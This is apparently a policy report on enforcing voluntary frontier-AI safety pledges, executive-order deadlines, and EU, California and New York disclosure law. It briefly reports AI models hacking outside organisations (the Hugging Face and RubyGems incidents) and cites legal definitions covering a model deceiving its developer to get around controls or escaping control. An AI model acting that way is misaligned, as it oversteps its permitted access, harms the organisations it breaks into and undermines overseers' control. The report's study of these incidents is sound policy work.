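The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, it must show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and mattered to their decisions. Suppose an AI company advertises that an independent auditor has checked the controls on its latest model. If no auditor has, and customers bought the model partly because of that claim, the FTC would have a strong case. If the company had promised only "robust" controls, deception would be harder to prove because its lawyers could dispute what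 the word means.

The FTC has used this power before against one of the signatories. In 2011 it accused Facebook, now Meta, of breaking promises about users' privacy that no statute had required the company to make. Facebook settled and accepted a binding order. In 2019, after the FTC concluded that Facebook had violated the order, the company agreed to pay $5 billion. But that penalty came eight years after the first accusation, and frontier models can become obsolete within months.

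Zweifel-Keegan writes in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that the FTC can enforce the commitments in the Accord too. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the agency, has been wary of acting against AI companies before anyone has proved harm. Under him, the FTC cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. He has taken a harder line since the Hugging Face hack and argues that a company can't blame its software for doing what someone told it to do. But Stan reports that he is also a vice chair of the White House task force that agreed the Accord's dates with the companies. He might have to decide whether to punish companies for failing at a plan that his own task force presented as a success.

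On 30 September, the day after the signing, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) reports that the investigation had begun that summer, so it can't have been a response to the Accord. The agency also planned to request information from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

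On 14 October, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal document demands of more than 50 pages each. The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Investigators can use the marketing materials and incident records to compare what the companies told customers with what happened. An investigation isn't a finding of wrongdoing, and neither company is known to face FTC charges over a broken safety promise.

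Under securities law, a company that sells shares can also be liable for misleading investors about something important. The rules for a prospectus are especially strict, and investors who bought shares under one with a serious misstatement generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. If Halden's prospectus falsely claimed that an outside auditor reviewed every model, shareholders could sue after an incident lowered the share price.

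Duball reports that Anthropic's prospectus mentions "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and the possibility that its models' autonomy could lead to real harm. Such warnings give a company only limited protection, because courts have sometimes found a warning misleading when it described something that had already happened as a mere possibility. A developer that has had incidents should therefore disclose them as well as the general risk.

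A customer can gain more control by negotiating a contract. A hospital could refuse to buy Halden's model unless the contract repeated the promises in the system card, required a yearly audit report and let the hospital end the contract if the audit went badly. If Halden broke those promises, the hospital could sue for its losses without waiting for the FTC. A large bank or a government department could probably get such terms, but someone paying for a monthly subscription has to accept the developer's terms.

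No publicly known case appears to have held an AI developer liable for breaking the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments or the Accord. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face hack, but the plaintiffs rely on a California law against computer intrusion, so they don't need to prove that OpenAI broke a promise.

Liability of this kind has the side effect of discouraging precise claims, which investigators can check more easily than vague ones. After the FTC's demands, Halden's lawyers might well ask its engineers to replace "990 of 1,000 requests" with "the vast majority of requests". A required minimum for system cards would stop a company from protecting itself by writing less.

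### Whether pledges lead to law or replace it

Supporters see pledges as a way to settle good practice before it becomes compulsory. The Center for AI Safety welcomed the 2023 commitments in *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, hoping they would help lead to binding rules. Pledges can also expose bad ideas before Congress writes them into law. The 2025 scoring exercise, for example, found several promises too vague to judge.

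Biden's order requiring developers to report test results came about three months after the 2023 commitments, which gives this view some support. But when the White House published the commitments, it also announced that it was working on an order, so the commitments may not have caused it.

Critics reply that a pledge lets politicians claim to have dealt with a problem. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, called self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure" and urged Congress to act, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). "Proven" is too strong for frontier AI, where companies kept some of their 2023 promises and outsiders can't tell whether they kept others. A company can also get credit for a promise before changing anything, which makes a law seem less urgent.

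The signatories disagree with the administration about what the Accord is for. According to the text, turning its promises into laws "may make sense" over time. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. Trump continued to oppose federal legislation, and Johnson dismissed an earlier House report on AI law as obsolete.

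When the president collected the 2023 pledges, he was also preparing a binding order. The president who collected the 2026 pledges wanted no binding rules, so the Accord looks more like a substitute for law, at least for now. It could still help legislators prepare a law if the audits produced useful evidence, such as which controls fail most often and what an audit costs. But the reports go only to company boards, so Congress would have to request or subpoena them.

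## Setting deadlines and judging whether they were met

The Accord had no deadlines when the companies signed it in September 2026, so a signatory that had done nothing by the end of November had not missed one.

### Writing a deadline that people can check

Suppose Halden, the invented company, promises to "strengthen outside review in the coming months". Nobody could ever prove that it had broken this promise. A stricter version might read:

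> By 30 June 2027, Halden's head of security will publish the outside auditor's summary of its tests of our monitoring system. If the summary is late, we will not release any new model until it is published.

The second promise has a named owner, a defined product, a date, a duty to publish and a consequence. Government orders often lack one or more of these.

When one agency is responsible for meeting a deadline, people know whom to ask about it. Executive Order 14409 made the Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly responsible for the benchmark and the testing framework. If the framework had been late, each could have blamed the other two. The Congressional Research Service lists the NSA as the lead on the benchmark and the Treasury as the lead on the framework, but the order names no lead for either.

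A deadline has to be tied to a product that a reader could look for. The order required CISA to release directives, which anyone can look up. But it also required the Secretary of War to "prioritize" the defence of his department's networks within 30 days, which he could do with a memo or a meeting that outsiders might not see.

A deadline works best if it doesn't depend on another task. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws gave the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) 90 days to consider a national reporting standard, starting once the Commerce Department had identified the state laws that conflicted with federal policy. Commerce missed its own deadline, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026), so the FCC's 90 days could not begin.

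Publication lets outsiders check the owner's claim to have met a deadline. Even for a classified product, an agency could publish a notice with the completion date and the name of the official who approved it.

Missing a deadline can have a consequence other than punishment, such as a written explanation to Congress or a second date on which somebody else takes over the work. The text in the Federal Register contains no penalty for lateness and no general duty to report that a task is finished.

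### Four tests applied to Executive Order 14409

An outsider can judge any deadline by asking whether the owner did the task, did it on time, published the result and put it to use. The answers can differ, since an agency might finish a framework early but find that no company reads it, or finish on time but announce it two weeks later. An announcement date therefore shows only the latest day the work could have been finished.

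Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, so its 30-day tasks fell due on 2 July and its 60-day tasks on 1 August.

| Task | Due | Done? | On time? | Published? | Put to use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA directives and guidance | 2 July | In part: a directive on software updates | Yes, 10 June | Yes | Yes, federal agencies have to follow it |
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | 2 July | Yes | Not established; announced 14 July | The launch, but not the terms for joining | Yes, by 14 July |
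| More cybersecurity hiring through the US Tech Force | 1 August | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Classified benchmark and threshold | 1 August | Officials have implied it | Not established | No, classified | Not established |
| Voluntary testing framework | 1 August | Yes, by officials' account | Probably | No | Probably |

A deadline marked "not established" may still have been met. Three more tasks due on 2 July are even harder to judge. The Committee on National Security Systems, the Secretary of War and the White House budget office could have done theirs in internal papers, so the lack of a public record would not show whether they met the deadline.

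That June, Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (White House, 2026) on the security of the networks the committee oversees. It sets requirements for those networks and describes how the committee governs them, but it does not record what the committee did.

### The tasks due on 2 July

CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on 10 June, three weeks before its deadline. The directive requires civilian agencies to fix the most dangerous software flaws quickly and lets them put off the rest. Agencies have to consider whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet, whether an attack can be automated, whether it would give attackers control of the system, and whether anyone is already exploiting the flaw. A flaw that meets all four criteria needs a fix within three days, according to the security news site CyberScoop.

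CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, had linked a coming directive to Trump's order. According to Daily Security Review's *CISA to Issue Binding AI Security Directive This Week* (2026), he promised on 4 June to issue it before the end of that week. If he meant this directive, it came a few days later than he had promised but still before the order's deadline. CISA had probably started on it before Trump signed the order, since it revised two older directives and came out only eight days after the signing.

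The directive covers only part of the task, because it deals only with how federal agencies install updates. The order also required CISA to expand services that improve AI-enabled defences, and to help local governments, rural hospitals and community banks get security tools. At the end of July, the law firm K&L Gates still expected further directives. CISA could reply that the order calls for directives and guidance only "as appropriate", which leaves CISA to decide how many are enough.

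The clearinghouse deadline is the one most likely to have been missed, but nobody has proved that it was. The order required the Treasury to "form" a clearinghouse by 2 July. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) dates the announcement of the clearinghouse, GOLD EAGLE, to 14 July. Officials must have formed it earlier, because according to the White House (2026) it had "already begun" to take in and rank reports of flaws by the time it was announced. They haven't said whether they formed it before or after 2 July. A dated charter or the date of the first report would settle the question.

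GOLD EAGLE also shows why it helps to check which parts of a finished product are new. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that officials said they had worked with Carnegie Mellon University on a new platform for receiving reports. But K&L Gates explains that the university's platform, VINCE, dates from 2020 and that CISA was already using it. The new part is a separate system that collects flaws found by AI, removes duplicates and sends some of the rest to VINCE. Building on a working system was sensible, and it probably helped officials launch so soon after the order.

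There is little evidence that people use the clearinghouse. A better measure than the reports it receives would be how many flaws software makers fixed because of it, and how fast. As of 29 July, companies still had no official guidance on how to take part. The law that protects them from liability when they share threat information with the government was due to expire on 30 September, and K&L Gates warned that it might not cover reports sent through a university's platform. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for the 2027 financial year.

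### The tasks due on 1 August

The deadline for the framework fell on a Saturday. On Monday 3 August, a White House official told Axios that the framework "was complete by the deadline". CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported the same news that day, also citing a White House official. This may have been the same person, so the two reports don't necessarily confirm each other.

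Some evidence suggests that the text wasn't finished by the 1 August deadline. Forlini reported that companies went to Washington on 4 August to review "the current draft", and that it was unclear whether the text was final. The best evidence is the index of records that the government withheld in the lawsuit over the framework, which dates the text to 31 July. Officials may have kept editing it after that, and the date doesn't prove that all three agencies had approved it. Still, the date supports the official's account, and no public evidence shows that the agencies missed the deadline.

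The framework fails the publication test because the White House has withheld it. The order never required publication, so this isn't a missed deadline.

It is harder to tell whether anyone uses the framework. The White House wouldn't tell Axios when companies would start using it. Officials reviewed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September, but they had been reviewing models all summer without a framework. Forlini reports, for example, that Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release and announced this on 21 July. The Astra review is therefore weak evidence that the framework changed anything. An agency could show that the framework had an effect by publishing how many developers have asked for a determination since August.

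Less is known about the benchmark, because the official's statement about the deadline mentioned only the framework. Officials have described the benchmarks and thresholds as classified, which implies that they exist but not that the NSA had finished them by 1 August.

The hiring task went to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which had to expand the ways cybersecurity specialists can join the US Tech Force, a federal recruitment programme. OPM had announced a cybersecurity role in the programme in April, before Trump's order, so that role can't count as the expansion. In August OPM told agencies to put technology recruitment at the centre of their staffing plans, but those plans came from an order of October 2025, according to Nextgov's *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center* (2026). To prove an expansion, OPM would need to publish the number of posts before and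 after 2 June.

### Who checked the 2023 order

Biden's administration reported far more about its deadlines. On 26 July 2024, 270 days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the White House announced that agencies had reported completing all the 270-day actions on schedule, as well as every earlier task. It also published a list of what they had done.

Some items on the list were less finished than the announcement implied. The US AI Safety Institute had released its guidelines on the misuse of powerful models only as a draft for public comment. The Commerce Department had "prepared and will soon release" a report on models with downloadable weights. A strict judge would mark the guidelines as half done and the report as done but unpublished.

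The White House was relying on what the agencies told it. Independent checks exist for the earlier deadlines. Researchers at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) split the order into 150 requirements and looked for public evidence, beyond the White House's own fact sheet, that each had been carried out. Their *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) covers the 21 requirements that were due within 90 days and that the White House called complete. The researchers confirmed that agencies had fully carried out 11 and made progress on 8, and found no conclusive evidence for the other 2. The confirmed share is 52 percent or 90 percent, depending on whether progress counts.

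Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* confirmed that 49 of 69 requirements, or 71 percent, had been met at 180 days. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, selected 13 management and hiring requirements due by March 2024 and found that agencies had fully carried out all of them (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

The auditor's perfect score and Stanford's lower ones are compatible, because the auditor chose requirements with clear expectations and Stanford's researchers used only public evidence. For instance, the Transportation Department may well have set up a working group on AI, but the researchers couldn't confirm it because they found no mention of the group beyond the fact sheet.

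Neither check covered the 270-day tasks. Stanford HAI last updated its tracker on 18 June 2024, five weeks before those tasks were due, and the auditor's sample ended in March. Anyone could look up the items that agencies had published, but the main evidence that agencies finished all the tasks on schedule is their own statements.

The researchers accepted that some results should stay secret. The Department of Homeland Security didn't publish its assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure, and even a list of agencies that hadn't finished theirs might have helped an attacker. The same reasoning applies to some of the tasks in Trump's order, such as the benchmark, but not to the number of people OPM hired. The researchers also wanted one public page that recorded the government's progress on AI policy. Such a page would be easy to write for Trump's order, which has only eight tasks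 with dates.

### Missed and postponed deadlines

The clearest missed deadlines in the United States come from Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws. Three tasks were due on 11 March 2026. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to issue guidance on how consumer protection law applies to AI models, and the Commerce Department had to publish a review of state AI laws and write rules tying broadband money to those laws. Axios reported that six weeks after the deadline, the agencies had neither completed nor announced any of the three. The lack of an announcement is better evidence of a missed deadline here than it is for tasks that don't have to produce public documents. An FTC spokesman also confirmed that the agency's statement was late by saying it would "come out very soon".

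The delay held up other work. The Justice Department had a task force ready to challenge state laws, but the Commerce Department was supposed to identify the laws for it. Companies and state legislators had to wait to learn which laws the government would challenge. Meanwhile, states kept writing AI bills, and the White House intervened in them one at a time.

The European Union's AI Act required a code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary guide to meeting binding duties, to be ready by 2 May 2025, but the European Commission didn't publish it until 10 July. The duties began on 2 August, so developers had 23 days to study the final code instead of three months. The harm was limited because the Commission couldn't fine them for another year. The Act also allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if the code wasn't finished by 2 August.

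The EU took a different approach with its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Most of the rules were due to apply in August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products a year later. Lawmakers moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). This was a postponement rather than a missed deadline, because they changed the law before the first date arrived. The technical standards companies needed were late, so keeping the date would have forced companies to guess how to comply. But job applicants have to wait 16 months longer for protection, and companies that had prepared on time gained little from doing so.

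Developers have been late with safety documents too. Under the Seoul commitments, companies had to publish their risk frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. xAI had only a draft by then and said a revised version would follow within three months. It published the final version in August 2025, about three months late and after it had released a new model, Grok 4, in July.

A commitment without a deadline leads to disputes over whether it was met. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the model's first card about three weeks later. Critics called the card late, while Google described the March version as experimental. The 2023 White House commitments required reports on significant new models but set no deadline for them, so both sides could defend their reading.

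### The Accord's schedule

On 3 December 2026, nine weeks after signing the Accord, its six signatories agreed to deadlines at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, Andrew Ferguson of the FTC and Scott Kupor, who runs OPM.

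| Date | What each company agreed to | What would let an outsider check it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The name of the team's head and its size |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name and confirmation |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | The roadmap itself |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | The text of the standards |
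| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Confirmation that the committee met |

Only the roadmap has to be public. The commitment to hold the board meeting is weaker than the others because the companies only "will aim to" do so, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company whose committee first met in March could say it had kept its promise because it had aimed for January.

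The schedule has no date for finishing an audit. Halden could hire an auditor on 31 December, receive its first report two years later and still meet every deadline. The board committees will also have little to review in January and will mostly hear from the company's own staff, because an auditor that starts at the end of December can hardly have tested a company's controls by then. The companies could fix this by setting dates in their roadmaps for the first audit report and a public summary.

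*White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. The task force asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on the risks to cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. Counted from 15 October, the 120 days end on 12 February 2027, so the task force will have 12 days to learn from the companies' January work and will probably have no audit results.

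### What a miss costs

An agency that misses a deadline in an executive order answers mainly to the president, who can press its head for an explanation or fire them but may prefer not to draw attention to the failure. Executive Order 14409 gives companies and citizens no right to sue over a late task. Congress can hold a hearing, but the delay often hurts whoever was waiting for the agency's work, as it did the Justice Department's task force.

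A company that misses a pledged deadline loses some of its reputation if people notice. xAI kept releasing models after missing the deadline for its framework. Missing the Accord's dates would be more embarrassing, because six competitors share them and reporters can ask each one on 1 January whether it has an auditor. A company that admits it is late has probably broken no law, unless it had told customers otherwise.

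A company that misses a statutory deadline may have to pay a fine, and a federal court can order a US agency that misses one to do what Congress required. Judges often set a new date, though, so an agency that loses in court may still get months of extra time. Legislators can also move the date, as they did in the EU.

### When late is better than rushed

It is sometimes better for an agency to miss a deadline than to meet it with poor work. Axios described the December 2025 order as giving agencies tough assignments on a tight timetable, with new policies that would have to survive in court. If Commerce had rushed out a weak list of state laws and a judge had thrown out the first case based on it, the administration would have been worse off than if the list had come two months late.

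The choice depends on how much harm delay does and how easy a mistake is to correct later. CISA was right to hurry with its directive, because attackers can exploit a flaw every day it goes unrepaired and the agency can amend a directive within weeks. The clearinghouse could also open with rough procedures and improve them later.

The NSA's threshold is different because outsiders can't spot a mistake in a classified test. The agency would do better to take an extra month to check the benchmark against models whose abilities it already knows. In the meantime, officials can keep examining new models under CAISI's agreements, as they did before the order.

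The six companies also deserve patience over audits, because they had four weeks, including Christmas, to find auditors for work that few firms have done. A company that signs with the first firm available will meet the deadline but may get a superficial audit. Halden would do better to announce on 31 December that it had chosen two candidates, explain what it still had to settle and commit to a date in February.

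An owner can often deliver something useful on the due date and finish it later. The AI Safety Institute did this in July 2024 when it released its draft guidelines for comment, giving developers a text to work from and critics time to find mistakes. This approach works only if the owner labels the work a draft and sets a date for the final version. Otherwise people may count the task as complete, and nobody will have a reason to finish it.

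## Fitting voluntary schemes with binding law

A company that misses one of the Accord's deadlines breaks only a voluntary commitment. But the law may already require the same company to give similar information to the European Union and California, and New York's requirements take effect on 1 January 2027.

### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act covers any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Each must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, as Xinhua reports. The Act adds stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations carries that risk. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold if it considers the model just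 as capable.

In the EU, the developer of a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The risks include cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of human control.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the voluntary code of practice for meeting these duties, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Meta declined in 2025, so it has the same legal duties but must show in some other way that it meets them. Signatories write a risk framework and send the EU AI Office a report on each model, usually before release. They must publish summaries only where doing so helps to assess or reduce the risks, so the regulator sees far more than the public does.

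The Act requires incident reports "without undue delay", and the code sets specific deadlines. A signatory has two days to make a first report of serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. It can now demand information, examine a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

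The amendments that postponed the EU's high-risk rules did not change these dates. From 2 December 2026, they also ban AI systems that generate sexual content without the consent of the people shown, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

### How the EU AI Office has used its powers

The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks and uses its formal powers when talks are not enough. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mätzler had found the office very cooperative until then. The office now expected companies to have their documents ready, and it sent extra questions to the developers of systemic-risk models.

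Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, counts more than 30 recipients but dates the requests to 1 September. The August date fits better with Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, in which Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week.

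Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that by mid-October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their models had hacked outside organisations over the summer. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) adds that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, whereas an office with no legal powers could only have asked again.

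Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. The exemption doesn't extend to testing "in real world conditions", which could describe a model breaking into a real company. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, so a court might not apply it to an accident. If the exemption applies, EU law would do little to regulate a model in the months before release, when its developer knows least about it. The Commission could still ask how a developer contains and monitors the models it already sells.

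The EU AI Act also doesn't make it entirely clear how serious an incident has to be before a company must report it, Euractiv notes in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack, but it filed no formal report on a later security incident known as RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in the article. The AI Office knew about the later incident and was in touch with the company. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face hack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Act defines a serious incident in terms of deaths, damage to health or property, disrupted infrastructure and violated rights, and a model can break into a network without clearly causing any of these.

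The Commission has threatened to go further. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission is not known to have fined a frontier developer or recalled a model.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of general models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold. When they release a model, they must publish a short report with basic facts such as its release date, intended uses and any restrictions.

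Developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must add summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Every three months, they send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

California defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute to the harm by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

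Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only large developers face a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. If Halden, the invented company, had revenue of $300 million, it would be legally required to report an incident but would face no fine under SB 53 for failing to.

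The law also affects early access. Giving someone a model mainly so they can evaluate it doesn't count as deployment, so Halden could send its model to government testers in March without publishing anything. Trusted partners who use the model to repair their own software are probably doing more than evaluating it. If so, Halden would have to publish its report by 1 April, when the partners get the model, rather than 4 May, when the public does.

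New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026. The amendments brought it close to SB 53, with the same compute and revenue thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). They also require developers to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened, even if they are still investigating.

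Large developers must also tell New York who owns them and help pay for a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The department can write detailed rules under the act, a power that California's office largely lacks. But New York left out SB 53's protections for employees who report dangers, the law firm Davis Polk notes. This is a loss, because a regulator may learn more from one worried engineer than from a company's quarterly summary.

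No penalty under SB 53 appears to be public yet. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the law's definitions, including its compute threshold. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect the same day.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | US federal scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
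| Who has duties | Developers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Developers of general models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with stricter duties above $500 million in revenue | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Nobody; developers can volunteer models above a classified hacking threshold |
| What the public gets | A summary of training data, and safety summaries where needed | A report on each model, and large developers' risk frameworks | As in California | Nothing under the order |
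| What officials get | Documents, risk assessments and access to the model on request | Incident reports and summaries of internal risks | As in California, plus ownership details | The model, for up to 30 days before partners |
| Incident reports | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | None |
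| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None |
| Start | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | June 2026 |

### What compute and capability thresholds miss

Suppose Halden trains a general model with 3×10<sup>26</sup> operations, 30 times the EU's threshold and three times the American states'. The model is good at writing and biology but mediocre at hacking. Halden must file reports with the EU and California, but the NSA's director may decide that the model is below the federal threshold.

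Halden also trains a specialised hacking model with 5×10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is half the EU's figure and a twentieth of California's. It could be well above the NSA's threshold without being subject to the stricter EU duties or either state law. SB 53 also covers only models designed for general use, and the EU's rules for general-purpose models have a similar limit, so a model that only attacks software could fall outside both at any size.

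Halden can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, so a compute threshold lets it plan for its duties. But computing power becomes a worse guide to danger as developers learn to train models more efficiently. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a model with a dangerous ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take about 6×10<sup>24</sup> in four years, which is below both thresholds.

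Suppose a small company downloads an open-weight model that took 2×10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, then uses 5×10<sup>24</sup> more to teach it to hack. California counts the original training when it measures the model, but it defines a frontier developer by the computing that the person has used, so the company probably has no duties there. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the original computing, and this company used only 2.5 percent.

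A capability threshold catches the small hacking model if somebody tests the model. The threshold misses dangers that the test doesn't cover and abilities that the testers fail to bring out. Halden also can't know whether a model meets the threshold until training is well advanced.

Regulators could use a compute threshold to decide which developers must test their models, then use the results to decide what those developers must do next. The EU comes closest to this, because the Commission can also regulate a capable model below the threshold as if it were above it. But the Commission would still need some way to learn about such a model, and a small company that develops one has no obvious reason to volunteer the information.

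### What happens when the duties diverge

Suppose the NSA tests Halden's general model after all and finds that the model can disable a water plant's controls. The finding is classified, so Halden can't lawfully pass it on. A few weeks later the EU AI Office asks Halden for every evaluation of the model's hacking ability.

Halden could send only its own test results, which showed no severe risk. Even if every sentence were true, the reply would mislead the regulator, and the Commission can fine a company for supplying misleading information. It would be safer to disclose that a government result exists and that Halden cannot share it. That disclosure may itself need American approval, so Halden should settle the wording with the agencies before the review begins.

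California's law, SB 53, lets developers withhold more. Halden can remove details from its published documents to protect national security if it describes what it removed, as far as secrecy permits, and keeps the full text for five years. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A broad confidentiality clause in a testing agreement could therefore excuse Halden from telling Californians something the law would otherwise require it to disclose. The agency might not intend this, so both sides should write the clause narrowly.

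Whether an event must be reported also depends on how each regime defines an incident. The Hugging Face hack was reportable in the EU, by Herbosch's reading. In California, an incident counts if it involves death or injury, if a catastrophic risk has caused harm, or if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that greatly increases such a risk. Nobody is known to have been hurt in the Hugging Face hack, and damage of $1 billion seems unlikely, so a duty to report it in California would probably depend on whether the model had deceived OpenAI. The federal testing scheme has no reporting duty.

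A company could exploit these gaps by applying the narrowest definition of an incident everywhere, or by keeping a model out of the EU to avoid the AI Office's questions. It could also write a vague risk framework, because California and New York can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework. A company that promises to stop work when a model fails a test takes on more legal risk than one that promises to "consider appropriate measures".

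Binding disclosures can also expose a broken voluntary promise. The Accord's six signatories promised outside checks on their controls but didn't promise to publish the results. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how much outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks. If Halden had signed the Accord and its next report listed no outside evaluators, readers would have good reason to ask what its auditor had checked. A false statement about those risks could bring a penalty. The promise and the law overlap only partly, because an auditor might check Halden's monitoring system without assessing any particular model.

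### Sharing models with foreign testers

The public still doesn't know whether the federal testing framework stops a developer from sharing a model with other governments, a question that Conner listed as open in October. Because the scheme is voluntary, such a limit would probably bind only developers that had agreed to it. A developer that stayed out could share its model with the British government, unless another law prevented it.

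Export controls can hinder voluntary sharing. While the June controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were in force, Anthropic would have needed a licence to give either model to British government testers. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that people disagree about what prompted the Commerce Department's letter. Some say Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. That account remains a rumour and differs from Anthropic's own, but a cautious developer might still ask Washington before sharing anything.

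Some sharing continues in practice. The UK AI Security Institute published results for Mythos 5 in December, although Anthropic had given that model only to selected organisations. But the European Commission had to seek American permission for the earlier Mythos model. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes access to frontier models as fragmented and ad hoc.

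The EU's power to demand access could lead to a direct conflict. If Commerce sent Halden a similar letter after the model had gone on sale in Europe, Halden would risk criminal penalties at home for obeying the AI Office and a large fine in Europe for refusing. Halden would probably withdraw the model from Europe, which would protect Europeans from that model, but their regulator would learn nothing about it. Commerce could avoid the problem by giving developers a standing licence to share models with named testing bodies in allied countries. The licence could require the same secure storage that American agencies use.

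### Accepting one regime's evidence in another

Regulators can reduce duplicate work even if their laws differ. California and New York already accept a system card in place of a separate report if it contains the required information. A developer can therefore use a document it used to publish voluntarily to show that it has met a legal duty.

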